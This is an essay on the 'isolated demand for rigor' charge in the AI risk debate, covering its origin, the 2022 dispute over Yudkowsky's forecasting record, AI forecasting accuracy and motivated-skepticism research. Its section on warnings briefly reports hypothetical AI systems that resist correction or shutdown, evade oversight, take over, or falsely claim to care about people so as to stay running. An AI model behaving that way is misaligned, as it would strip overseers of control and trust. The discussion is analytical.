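# The charge of isolated demands for rigor in the AI risk debate

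## What the accusation means and where it came from

Accusing someone of an isolated demand for rigor means saying that they hold a claim they oppose to a stricter standard of evidence than comparable claims they accept. The phrase dates from 2014 and did not originally concern artificial intelligence (AI). People on both sides of the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have since adopted it.

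Suppose a columnist rejects a forecast that AI systems may escape human control within ten years. Her reason is that no experiment has shown this happening and no model of it has a record of correct predictions. Later in the column she writes that engineers will deal with the dangers of AI as they come up, though she has no experiment or tested model for that either. A reader who accuses her of an isolated demand for rigor is complaining that her own prediction fails the test she set for the forecast, not claiming that the forecast is right.

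The charge needs a comparison case, a claim that the accused person accepts on weaker evidence, because without one the person just has high standards. Here the comparison case is the columnist's confidence in engineers.

### Stolen cattle and six restaurants

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, introduced the phrase in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (August 2014). He starts from a passage by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, the Greek thinker who held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Perry imagines a man who claims Heraclitus's ox on the grounds that it has changed since Heraclitus bought it, and so isn't the one he paid for. Perry thinks Heraclitus would quickly find some humbler notion of identity that let him keep his ox. In Alexander's version, Heraclitus is a cattle rustler in the Old West who tells the ranchers who catch him that nothing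 remains the same thing over time, so the cows can't be theirs. Yet he puts his takings in the bank and expects to get them back, which relies on the ordinary notion of identity.

Alexander does not object to the theory itself. Someone could live by it consistently and give up property like a holy madman, or could hold it as a perspective on life and still deal with the world in the usual terms. The rustler invokes it only when he wants other people's cows, and Alexander uses "stealing cows" as shorthand for this fault through the rest of the essay.

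In Alexander's political example, the journalist Matt Yglesias had argued against humanitarian air strikes on the grounds that the same money would do far more good if given to the top charity of GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness. At the time, that meant malaria prevention. Alexander disputed the numbers, but he also objected that no existing government programme could pass this test. Yglesias presumably supported plenty of them, such as the public broadcaster PBS, without ever asking the government to close them and spend the money on malaria. Alexander saw the same pattern in conservatives who complain that their taxes pay for sex education they think immoral, since the same rule would excuse liberals from paying for wars and libertarians from paying almost any tax.

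Alexander's case against Yglesias depends partly on the word "presumably", since Alexander picked the comparison himself. A commenter under the essay, blacktrance, defended Yglesias by suggesting that he may only have been telling people who judge policies by their total benefit what their own principles implied, in which case he needn't apply those principles to PBS. Another commenter, Emp, replied that money saved on air strikes would not go to malaria, and that a rule against all spending except the most cost-effective kind makes no sense when applied to only one item. Emp seems to have the stronger argument, at least on the facts as Alexander gives them. Still, the exchange shows how much the charge depends on what the accused person was trying to do.

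Alexander's example from science best fits later arguments about AI. An imaginary Science Czar assesses research on the minimum wage. One team finds that minimum wages help the economy, with p < 0.05, meaning that if they had no effect, a result at least this strong would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty. The Czar calls this a shoddy criterion and asks for p < 0.01, or one time in a hundred. Five years later the team meets that standard, but he objects that the study found only a correlation and asks for a randomised trial. Governments split their countries in half and run different wage laws in each half for a decade, and the trial again favours the minimum wage. The Czar then wonders whether other teams ran the same trial, found nothing interesting and never published.

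Then somebody reports a slight, statistically insignificant trend towards the minimum wage making things worse in six Ohio restaurants, and the Czar declares the debate over.

All of the Czar's objections to the first team were reasonable, and Alexander says he has a lot of sympathy with the first of them. Anyone who saw only that correspondence would take the Czar for a careful official. The fault lies in the difference between his two decisions, so nobody can find it by examining either one alone. Alexander says he often sees the same thing in medicine, where an enthusiast for some new cancer cure dismisses twenty studies that found no effect because the investigators may have been biased or may have randomised badly. The one study the enthusiast likes could just as easily have the same faults.

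### The man who is strict about everything

Alexander makes an exception for the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the factor analysis behind IQ but is equally hard on everything else. IQ researchers use factor analysis to infer a hidden common ability from the way scores on different tests rise and fall together. Alexander objects to people who talk freely about the crime rate, which lumps together arson, theft and property damage although each may rise for its own reasons, but refuse to discuss IQ until someone supplies a perfect factor analysis.

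Even this comparison is somewhat weak. Kieran M, another commenter, pointed out that people in Britain who follow the subject already distrust police crime figures, partly because the police may record several crimes as one. They prefer a large survey of the public's own experience of crime. Someone who distrusts the police figures and also doubts IQ is being consistent.

The exception for Shalizi also limits what the charge can show. If his doubt about IQ is sound, it is still sound when a hypocrite repeats it. A commenter who signed as Plato's Beard objected to Alexander that an argument is not flawed just because some people apply it inconsistently, especially when others apply it consistently. This seems right. The charge is evidence about how a person is reasoning, and perhaps a reason to trust that person's judgement less, but the objection they raised still needs an answer.

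Alexander's test often gives someone who can't follow a technical argument a way to assess it. He mentions an argument for the truth of the Gospels that uses Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising a belief as evidence arrives. He writes that if he had known none of the mathematics, he would have checked whether the same argument worked equally well for Mormonism, which he calls the control group for Christianity.

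In the comments on the essay, Shmi Nux had already made the charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers warning about AI, though the subject was physics. Shmi Nux complained that Yudkowsky applied scientific standards to everything except his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics, which no experiment has distinguished from its rivals. Others answered that Yudkowsky used one standard throughout, Bayesian reasoning, and regarded ordinary scientific method as a rough approximation to it. The two sides therefore disagreed about which standard he held, and until they settled that, neither could show whether he had departed from it.

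### Neighbouring complaints

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists two fallacies similar to the isolated demand for rigor. They are the double standard and special pleading, which is failing to apply a general principle one holds to a case that interests the arguer. Its example of a double standard is an employer who requires a higher test score from women than from men. The entry adds that this is a fallacy only on the presumption that both should meet the same standard. The same condition applies to an isolated demand for rigor, because there are sometimes good reasons for unequal standards, for instance when one claim has a much lower prior (the probability a person gives it before weighing the new evidence).

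Moving the goalposts means changing the test for a claim after the claim has passed it, as the Science Czar does to the first team. Someone who sets one impossible test and never changes it can still be making an isolated demand for rigor if they exempt their own side.

A "you too" argument answers criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, defends the better uses of it with an old example: a sportsman whom critics call barbarous for killing hares asks them why they eat meat. The critics must then explain what makes their case different, which Hitchcock thinks is fair to ask, though the question does not prove that hunting is harmless. The charge of an isolated demand works in much the same way, except that it compares the standards a person applies to two claims, while the sportsman compares what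 his critics say with what they do.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply evidence or lose the argument. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who reports meeting a green alien can't meet that burden by telling doubters to prove him wrong. Arguments about the burden of proof are about who has to produce evidence, whereas the charge is about how much evidence the other person then asks for, so someone can rightly bear the burden and still be held to an unfair standard.

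The most closely related idea is motivated skepticism, which means examining unwelcome claims more harshly than welcome ones because they are unwelcome. LessWrong's *Motivated Skepticism*, an entry in the wiki of a web forum about reasoning, explains that this is a mistake because disliking a claim is not generally evidence against it. It helps to distinguish motivated skepticism from an isolated demand for rigor, though some writers treat them as one idea. An isolated demand is a pattern in what someone accepts and rejects, and it can come from ignorance or habit, with no motive behind it. Motivated skepticism is a claim about causes in the person's mind, and psychologists have run experiments on it.

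People can also easily suspect the motive behind a demand for rigor without having shown that the demand is selective. In *bad faith uses of scientific 'rigor'*, the researcher Spencer Greenhalgh describes the response to a critical study of a Mormon Twitter hashtag that he and Amy Chapman had presented. One participant in the hashtag who found the video wrote that his dissertation supervisor would have been appalled by the sample size. Another, who had two degrees in psychology, questioned Greenhalgh's credentials because he had never heard of educational psychology. The study was a close reading of 1,400 tweets with no statistical analysis, so the complaint about sample size did not apply, and Greenhalgh concludes that these critics would have disliked the work whatever it contained. He may well be right, but he gives no instance of either man accepting a smaller sample or weaker credentials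 from someone he agreed with, which is the evidence needed to accuse them of an isolated demand for rigor.

### Warnings and assurances about AI

In the argument over AI risk, a warning is a claim that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes two from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance its makers can correct, but the warnings are about systems capable enough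 to prevent correction.

Some recent warnings come with dates and numbers. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), AI systems with their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke at the same event and was also alarmed, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026).

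An assurance is a claim that AI is or will be safe, or that people can manage its dangers as they appear. SE Gyges makes one in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, arguing that AI is roughly a normal science, perhaps more dangerous than physics or biology, and that people should reduce its risks in much the way they reduce those of other sciences and engineering projects. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls for intervention against the leading laboratories, but he too thinks that AI innovation could continue "free from all the doom" if they changed their approach.

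A sceptic here is someone who doubts the warnings, without necessarily offering assurance that AI is safe. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer lists what he thinks has to happen before AI destroys humanity: a sudden development must make self-improvement possible, lead to superintelligence, give the systems intentions, and make them want to destroy us. He finds nothing close to adequate scientific evidence that this will ever happen. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts near-term forecasts but argues that the unknowns multiply too fast for anyone to plan around distant forecasts, and recommends working on present problems instead. Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) name the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell among those who make a similar complaint about distraction. They also observe that scepticism about existential risk has received little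 rigorous treatment despite all the coverage.

No experiment can yet settle this directly, because nobody has built systems far more capable than people in general. Researchers can test current models, but applying the results to much stronger systems takes a further argument, and the two sides don't accept each other's arguments. Years of good behaviour would be consistent with assurances of safety, but also with a warning that trouble begins only when a system can get away with it. Bad behaviour in current models fits both the warnings and Gyges's picture, in which engineers find faults and repair them.

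Expert opinion doesn't settle how likely AI systems are to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers such scenarios, and expert views on their likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel.

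So each side can call the other speculative and be partly right. Christiano's 10% is a judgement, with no record of past takeovers behind it. His hopes are also untested. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that he hopes AI systems will work out the solution themselves. On the other side, daveshap dismisses the warnings as speculation in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, then invites readers to ask Claude and ChatGPT whether they care about human life. "It does," he reports. That is evidence of what today's chatbots say, but very weak evidence about a far more capable system, since one that did not care, and wanted people to leave it running, would have good reason to say the same.

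## What must be true for the charge to hold: the dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Someone who accuses another person of an isolated demand for rigor relies on three premises, though they rarely spell out all of them:

1. The person demands a standard of evidence, S, before accepting claim X.
2. The same person accepts another claim, Y, without S.
3. X and Y are alike in whatever determines the right standard.

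If all three are true, the person is applying S selectively. In the columnist's case, X is the forecast that AI will escape control, S is an experiment or a tested model, and Y, the comparison case, is her confidence in engineers. Accusers tend to leave out the claim that X and Y are alike, but the charge depends on it, because different claims can reasonably require different evidence. Most people, for example, want better evidence for a ghost than for a late bus.

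If the charge against the columnist holds, she could lower the bar for the forecast and weigh it on whatever evidence exists, or raise the bar for her own confidence in engineers and stop reassuring people. Whatever she does, her readers could also trust her judgement on the subject less. The three premises don't favour any of these remedies, and none of the remedies makes the forecast true. If she lowers the bar, the evidence may still not support the forecast. If she raises the bar for her confidence in engineers, readers have two unproved claims instead of one. Trusting her less doesn't support the forecast either, because her opinion was never much evidence about AI.

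In 2022 several people argued over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky could claim a good record of predicting AI. One of them made the charge explicitly, the accused answered it, and both sides wrote enough for readers to check each premise.

### A boast and a rebuke

Metaculus is a website where people put probabilities on future events and are scored once the outcome is known. In April and May 2022, after a run of new AI systems, its forecasters twice cut several years from their expected wait for a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can). Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter, writing that the new systems hadn't changed his mind at all and that other people could have worked it out earlier too.

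The mockery rests on a sound principle. A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, because if she expects to move it five years earlier by next spring, she already has a reason to move it now. If a group's estimates keep moving in the same direction, the group may be reacting too slowly. But one of the Metaculus forecasters, David Johnston, had a defence. The question required a single system to handle both language tasks and a game, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. When DeepMind built Gato, which did both, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

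In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky was sneering at people who publish their forecasts while publishing none himself. Jotto999 is a pseudonymous Metaculus user who had made predictions on 1,114 questions. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. He wrote that anyone who wants prestige as a forecaster must register forecasts in advance, give probabilities, and word the forecasts so clearly that people will agree on whether the event happened. They must also make enough forecasts to rule out luck and selection.

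He also quoted an exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In it, Yudkowsky said he had come off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky also credited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with correct bold predictions. He added that Christiano could start producing "a track record like this" by stating what he expected of the next five years.

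Yudkowsky had explained that he avoided dates because he thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his research on forecasting, and that Yudkowsky could not know how good his intuitions were if he never tested them.

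### Garfinkel's list of misses

A month later, the researcher Ben Garfinkel also discussed Yudkowsky's record, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give this view no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

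Ben Garfinkel offered six examples from Yudkowsky's forecasting record and considered two of them fairly clear misses. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples are more open to dispute. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with little computing power finding a deep insight, after which its AI would improve itself and soon take over. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive when they had large gaps, and had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which try to infer how advanced AI will behave from a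 theorem about rational choice. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky's record. In a footnote, he wrote that cherry-picking is normally bad, but that he hoped it was fair here because Yudkowsky already commands great respect and often draws attention to his own successes. He judged the record "at best fairly mixed". He put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%, and later said that he might drop the example about coherence arguments.

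None of the six examples is a scored forecast. Jotto999 shared the post on Twitter anyway.

### Bensinger's charge and Jotto999's replies

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the research institute Yudkowsky had founded, noticed that Jotto999 treated two uses of "track record" differently. Jotto999 had objected when Yudkowsky claimed a good track record for himself, Hassabis and Amodei based on predictions made in words, saying the phrase should be kept for things like Metaculus forecasts. But Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky, which used the same phrase and was also based on predictions made in words. Bensinger found the narrow definition odd in itself, because it would leave both the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C out of Pauling's track record. He could have accepted the definition if Jotto999 had applied it consistently,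 but the inconsistency made it look to him like an isolated demand for rigor.

Jotto999 replied that Bensinger was attacking an exaggerated version of his view. He agreed that Garfinkel's post doesn't supply a forecasting record either. But he thought that when someone without a record tells people they have been anticipating events well, it is quite reasonable to point out their apparent mistakes, even if nobody can score them. He argued that Bensinger's rule would prevent him from questioning any pundit whose predictions he can't formally score, which is nearly all of them.

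Jotto999 also thought that Yudkowsky had invited the test by telling people how well he anticipated things while keeping his forecasts in a form that nobody could score. He said he would eagerly criticise other pundits for doing the same, and would share other people's criticism of them too. A complaint about one-sided criticism would have made more sense to him if Yudkowsky or his admirers had been unsure about Yudkowsky's forecasts.

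He also treated the standard as a matter of degree, writing that bets tell us less than a series of Metaculus forecasts but more than nothing. He had considered discussing bets that Yudkowsky had lost, but left them out, partly to keep the essay on its main point. He did add a link to Christiano's assessment of the 2008 debate, because Yudkowsky had claimed to come out of it better than Hanson and the result was more mixed. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly beaten Hanson on how soon AI would matter, but that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008.

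Bensinger called this a much more defensible position and described how he thought the argument should have gone. Jotto999 would have said that the 2008 debate is hard to turn into clear predictions, and that he wished everyone involved had made far more Metaculus-style forecasts around 2010. He would have added that such forecasts would probably have shown Yudkowsky to be worse on the subject than Christiano, and perhaps worse than the others. Bensinger would have disagreed with that last claim but agreed that explicit probabilities would have helped. They would not have needed to argue about what a "real" track record is, though they would still have disagreed about how much formal forecasts matter. Bensinger guessed that a large set of them would supply between 1% and 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about AGI, and he thought Jotto999 was treating them as nearly all of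 it.

Bensinger also objected that Jotto999 should argue openly for the demand in his Twitter profile, to replace opinions with forecasts, instead of using it against one man when almost nobody in the field meets it. A bystander disagreed, thinking that Jotto999 had argued for the general view before and didn't have to repeat it every time so long as he held everyone to the same standard. The bystander thought Yudkowsky was a natural person to single out because of his standing and because he had said that his record was good.

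The bystander seems to be right. Criticizing the most prominent offender first is selective only if the critic would excuse the others. There is some evidence that Jotto999 wouldn't. When a commenter argued that Elon Musk's continued success must reflect good judgement, Jotto999 replied that Musk's predictions about his own field are famously bad. David Manheim, who later reviewed the essay, still thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky when so few people in that community have a significant forecasting record. His criticism of its emphasis is fair, but it isn't evidence of a double standard.

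### Did Jotto999 demand scored forecasts?

Jotto999 plainly demanded rigor, but it is less clear which claim he wanted it to support. In his essay, he originally wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed a great forecasting track record. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, commented that he would have laughed at such a claim, but that the remarks Jotto999 quoted were more reasonable. Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". Bensinger read the remarks even more narrowly. He took them to mean only that Metaculus was wrong on one very difficult question, a claim that doesn't require a long track record.

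Christiano's experience counts against the narrow reading. He wrote that Yudkowsky had repeatedly claimed to predict things better than other people and had treated this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. Yudkowsky's reply to the essay also counts against that reading. He claimed one of the tweets as a successful advance prediction because it implied that the Metaculus forecast would shift again within three years, and the forecast shifted within a month.

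That reply also illustrates why someone might want scored forecasts. Eli Tyre pointed out that if Metaculus hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, added that most Metaculus users would have predicted a five-year move at some point within three years, because the estimate jumps around so much. The median date for general AI was 2036 at one point in July 2022, 2043 in September, and later 2038. Predicting that the date would move earlier again was therefore fairly safe.

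So the first premise holds for the claim that Yudkowsky has shown himself to be a good forecaster, and the demand was reasonable for that claim.

### Did he accept the comparison case without them?

Bensinger's evidence is a retweet, which doesn't show that Jotto999 agreed with everything in Garfinkel's post. When Bensinger asked, Jotto999 denied that the post establishes a track record. Bensinger's complaint about the wording is still fair. Garfinkel says "track record" throughout, and Jotto999 had just insisted in an essay that the phrase has strict requirements, so he could have mentioned that the post doesn't meet them.

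The comments on Jotto999's own essay contain a stronger comparison case. He wrote there that estimates of human extinction near 99% are too high by a factor of roughly 1,000 in odds, which is about the difference between 10% and 99% (odds of 1 to 9 and 99 to 1, a factor of 891). One of his main reasons was that forecasters with good scores give far lower figures. The commenter MondSemmel asked how anybody could know that such forecasters are good at predicting extinction, since no one would be left to score them.

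The essay partly answers this by arguing that people with good calibration on three-year questions, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, should have a better chance on thirty-year questions than people who have never shown any. This is a plausible argument, not a measured result. Jotto999 relied on it for his own view of extinction while refusing to accept Yudkowsky's arguments in place of a forecasting record. Bensinger would have had a better case if he had pointed to this instead of the retweet, though Jotto999 could answer that his forecasters had at least passed some test.

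### Are the two claims alike?

Whether the charge holds depends on which claim Jotto999 accepted from Garfinkel's post. One possible claim is that Yudkowsky hasn't shown his record to be good. This needs less evidence than the boast that he is unusually reliable. A few confident mistakes are enough to cast doubt on that boast, but a few successes can't establish it, since even a poor forecaster has some. If Jotto999 accepted only that Yudkowsky hasn't shown his record to be good, the charge fails because the two claims are not alike.

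But Garfinkel also concluded that Yudkowsky has some tendency to express dramatic views with too much confidence, and in the comments he called this a substantial bias. Supporting that general claim requires a fair sample of Yudkowsky's predictions, just as supporting the boast does. Anyone who accepts the claim based on six chosen examples, but rejects Yudkowsky's chosen successes as evidence for the boast, is applying two standards to very similar claims.

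The log score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows why the sample matters. It can compare a forecaster with someone who always says 50%. On this comparison, a forecaster who says 90% gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 points, if the event happens, and loses about 2.32 points if it doesn't, since log₂(0.1/0.5) is about −2.32. Each miss therefore cancels nearly three successes. If Yudkowsky had put 90% on both of the predictions that Garfinkel considers clear misses, six successes at the same confidence would have put him ahead of someone who always said 50%. Nobody can calculate his actual score, because nobody has counted his successes and he seldom gave probabilities.

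The parts of Yudkowsky's record that can be scored are scattered. By 2022 a public register of bets listed two losses and no wins for him. He had a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether the world will end by 2030, but a commenter argued that the odds on such a bet are weak evidence of anyone's confidence. He had also agreed to a bet with Christiano on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. AI reached that standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky earns one point more than Christiano on the log score for having given the outcome twice the probability. A single question gives little evidence of forecasting skill, and Christiano had said in advance that the result would be mostly noise.

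Garfinkel's critics made a version of the charge against him too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, and that most people have no such record only because they never made a big claim. Judging people by a list of their worst predictions therefore rewards those who keep quiet. Another commenter objected that Garfinkel had used writing Yudkowsky had disowned, since Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel replied that founding an organisation around the belief that a technology will soon kill everyone is not like writing a silly school essay, and that Yudkowsky holds a very similar belief today.

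That is a good answer about the nanotechnology example, but it doesn't address Ngo's point. Garfinkel wanted to show that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than other people who have thought hard about AI, but he hadn't examined their records in the same way. He later accepted that readers could fairly call his central claim under-supported.

The charge against Jotto999 holds on a fairly small point, that he accepted a loose sense of "track record" when it suited him. He responded by applying a stricter standard to the comparison case, agreeing that Garfinkel's post doesn't establish a record either. This conceded little, and it left Yudkowsky with no established record, good or bad. Bensinger preferred a looser standard for both claims, and said he would then be happy to grant that Yudkowsky's record includes failures as well as successes.

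### How the scored forecasters did

Jotto999 required formal forecasting from anyone who boasts about their predictions. He also treated people with good forecasting scores as the better guides to AI, but later results make that look doubtful.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. His own forecasts predicted faster progress than most, but several were still far too slow.

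| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

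The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. His own estimate had been a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, and his unscored remark was more accurate than the survey median, though the AI critic Gary Marcus had called it "pure fantasy".

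Other evidence is more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey covering that year alone. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on most of the other tests and far off only on Cybench, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, five years later than it did.

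The errors haven't always been in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed Metaculus's record on AI questions and described a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions that found weak and inconclusive signs of a bias towards faster progress. A later analysis found that Metaculus had scored worse on some AI questions than on its questions overall.

Todd's results shouldn't be counted as many separate failures, because a single mistake, about whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, would have made a forecaster wrong on most of the questions in the table. He explains that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether it would continue, and that many of his numbers were a compromise between that trend and the slower one. Someone who always expects AI to arrive quickly would have looked very good over these 18 months, but the same habit had led Yudkowsky to expect superhuman AI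 by about 2010. None of the questions concerned catastrophe.

So a good score on world politics, or even on last year's AI benchmarks, is a weaker reason to trust someone about AI than Jotto999 supposed. His requirement for people who boast holds up much better, because Todd could find out how wrong everyone was only by checking dated, numerical forecasts. He could also use them to work out why he had been wrong. He had given too little weight to the faster trend, and he had misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like one from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts after that were more accurate.

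## Do people examine unwelcome claims more harshly?

The dispute over Yudkowsky's record was about which claims Jotto999 accepted and on what evidence, and nobody had to settle why. But people who make the charge usually also suspect motivated skepticism. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this habit as asking whether we can believe a claim we like, but whether we must believe one we dislike.

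Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly using political topics. They have repeatedly found that people treat unwelcome evidence more harshly, but have had much more trouble showing that people do so because it is unwelcome.

### Murder rates and a strip of paper

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment. Its subjects were 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Each student saw one study that found a deterrent effect and one that found the opposite, and the experimenters varied which method produced which result.

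Supporters and opponents each rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. Because the experimenters had switched the methods around, a difference in quality between the two methods can't explain this. Each side also reported that reading both studies had strengthened its original view, a result called attitude polarization.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez looked for the same habit outside politics in 1992, as Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts. They told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some people that green meant they had the deficiency and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour,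 so the first group appeared to be healthy and the second appeared to have the deficiency. People in the second group waited longer before accepting that the test was over, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 students in the first and 136 in the second. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They thought up objections to the arguments they disagreed with and accepted the others uncritically, although the experimenters had urged them to be even-handed. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose people who agreed with them.

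That last habit can produce a double standard even in someone who judges everything they read fairly. A person who reads mostly critics of AI forecasts will know of many flaws in the forecasts and few in the assurances that the risk is low.

### Is one side worse?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The experiments tested whether people judged otherwise identical information more favourably when it supported their politics. On average they did, with a correlation of 0.245, where 0 would mean no bias. The correlation was about the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

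A correlation of 0.245 accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's ratings. If one person reads the version of a study that suits her politics and another reads the version that doesn't suit his, she will give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. This assumes groups of equal size and ratings that follow a bell curve. So the bias is real, but many people in these experiments must have rated an unwelcome study as highly as others rated a welcome one.

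Baron and Jost objected in *False Equivalence* that the original researchers had chosen their issues and materials for other purposes, and in ways that made a difference between left and right hard to detect. They also argued that the experiments don't measure bias, because a rational person would behave the same way. Ditto and colleagues answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered many of the issues at the core of political conflict and compared the two sides fairly. But they said their findings don't settle which side is more biased.

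Researchers who disagreed about this question have since studied it together. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, reports two studies with 6,181 Americans that measured how much people revised their beliefs when given evidence. The differences between left and right were very small.

All of this concerns American politics, and it can't show whether sceptics or people worried about AI are more biased. But it gives some reason to doubt anyone who is sure that only the other side is biased.

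### Surprise without a motive

Baron and Jost's second objection matters more for the charge. If a thermometer in a living room reads 60°C, a sensible person suspects the thermometer, because a broken thermometer is more likely than a room that hot. She would have trusted the same thermometer if it had read 20°C. Similarly, someone who has good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder should be more suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. She has a low prior for that finding, so we should expect her to scrutinize it more harshly even if she doesn't care which answer is true.

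Lord and colleagues accepted that their students could reasonably think worse of a study with a surprising result. They faulted the students for then counting the two studies as further support for the belief that had led them to discount one. A fair-minded person who reads two equally good studies with opposite results might remain as confident as before, but in a simple case like this she shouldn't become more confident.

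So polarization would be better evidence of a fault than harsh ratings are, but later researchers have had trouble finding it. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people strongly favoured essays on their own side. The polarization they found on capital punishment was in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes: Is Polarization the Norm?* (1996) concluded that polarization is real but infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three survey experiments and found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushed people further the other way. The harsh ratings have therefore held up better than the polarization, but they are also easier to explain by a difference in priors.

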